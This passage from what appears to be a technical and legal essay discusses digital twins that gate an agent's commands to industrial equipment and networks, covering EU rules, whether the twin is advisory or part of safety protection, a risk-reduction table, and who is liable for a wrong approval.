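The standards that define network twins aren't laws, and they don't set a maximum error or failure probability. The EU's NIS2 Directive requires telecom operators to manage risks to their networks and report serious incidents, but it doesn't require them to use a twin or set a minimum accuracy for one.

The AI Act will rarely fill this gap. A base station doesn't count as a high-risk product if it needs an outside assessor only because of radio interference that doesn't affect health or safety. The Act classes safety components of critical digital infrastructure as high-risk, but these are systems that protect people or the physical equipment, such as fire alarms in data centres, so a gate that only keeps traffic flowing probably doesn't qualify. If a factory robot depends on the network, the Machinery Regulation makes the robot's manufacturer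 responsible for keeping it safe when the connection fails.

### Advice above the protection, or part of it

An engineer can use the twin as an advisory layer above independent protection, or count it as part of the protection. Suppose that, without any protection, an agent's commands would take the vessel past its limit once a year, but the company will tolerate this only once in 5,000 years. The table shows how much the twin's gate must contribute.

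| Independent shutdown system | What the gate has to achieve | Failure-free demands needed as evidence |
|---|---|---|
| None | miss at most 1 in 5,000 | about 15,000 |
| Fails 1 time in 500 | stop 9 out of 10 | 29 |
| Fails 1 time in 5,000 | nothing | none |

With a good shutdown system, the twin can be purely advisory and needs no safety evidence. The middle row is also realistic, because it requires no more than the tenfold risk reduction that IEC 61511 allows. That reduction holds only if the gate and the shutdown system fail independently, which they won't if both rely on the same pressure sensor.

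An advisory twin can still make a plant more dangerous. The company may rely on its forecasts to run the vessel at 8.6 bar instead of 8.0. If the shutdown system then has to act ten times as often, accidents become ten times as frequent, even though the system itself hasn't changed.

The main argument for making the twin part of the protection is that fixed limits are crude. In the Simplex example, a twin that modelled the vessel's heater could lower the monitor's switching point from 8.7 to 8.4 bar as soon as heating started.

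Engineers can get some of this benefit without relying on the twin by letting it only make the protection stricter. The twin can then lower the switching point from 8.7 bar but not raise it, so a wrong forecast causes an unnecessary stop at worst. This is enough only if 8.7 bar is safe without the twin. If the heater can start at any time, engineers have to fix the switching point at 8.4 bar, block the heater with a separate interlock, or prove that the twin is reliable enough. None of the published tests comes close to proving that, so the twin should remain advisory where people could get hurt.

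A communication network usually has no equivalent of a factory's shutdown system. If a test in the twin is the only barrier between a faulty configuration and the live routers, the twin is part of the network's protection, even if the operator doesn't classify it that way. An operator may accept weaker evidence when a mistake would only slow down video, but emergency calls need a second barrier, such as a separate network that can carry them.

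### Who answers for a wrong approval

A twin can't be legally responsible for what it approves, so a company or a person has to be. Under the Machinery Regulation, the manufacturer takes responsibility for a machine's compliance by drawing up its declaration of conformity.

A factory can take over the manufacturer's role by changing a machine. Suppose it connects an agent and a twin to a robot in a way the manufacturer didn't plan for. If this creates a new hazard or increases a risk, and the robot then needs protective devices that alter its safety control system, the European Union treats the factory as the manufacturer. The factory must assess the modified robot and declare, on its sole responsibility, that it complies.

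Outside machinery, the AI Act has a similar rule for a change of purpose. If a plant buys a twin meant for saving energy and turns it into a high-risk safety component, the plant takes on the provider's duties. The original vendor must then share technical documents and known failure modes, unless it has clearly ruled out such a change. That exclusion could leave the plant with the duties but without the documents, so a buyer should check for it before relying on the twin.

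The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers products sold after 9 December 2026 and treats software as a product. Someone injured by a defective twin can therefore claim compensation from its manufacturer, even if the manufacturer's later update caused the defect. EU law also makes employers responsible for their workers' safety, even when a worker makes a mistake, so a company can't pass the blame to a worker who had 30 seconds to approve a proposal that came with a reassuring but false forecast. After a network outage, the network operator answers to its customers and regulators, and may then claim against the twin's vendor under their contract.

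To find out who was at fault, investigators need the sensor readings, the twin's version and settings, the limit, the gate's verdict and any human decision, all as they were at approval. Van Schalkwyk and Whiteley call for a similar record, an "incident replay package" for reconstructing a decision exactly. This is one of their most useful requirements and among the easiest to test, because an inspector can pick an old approval and ask the company to reproduce it. A company would fail this test if its twin overwrote its settings every night without keeping the old ones.
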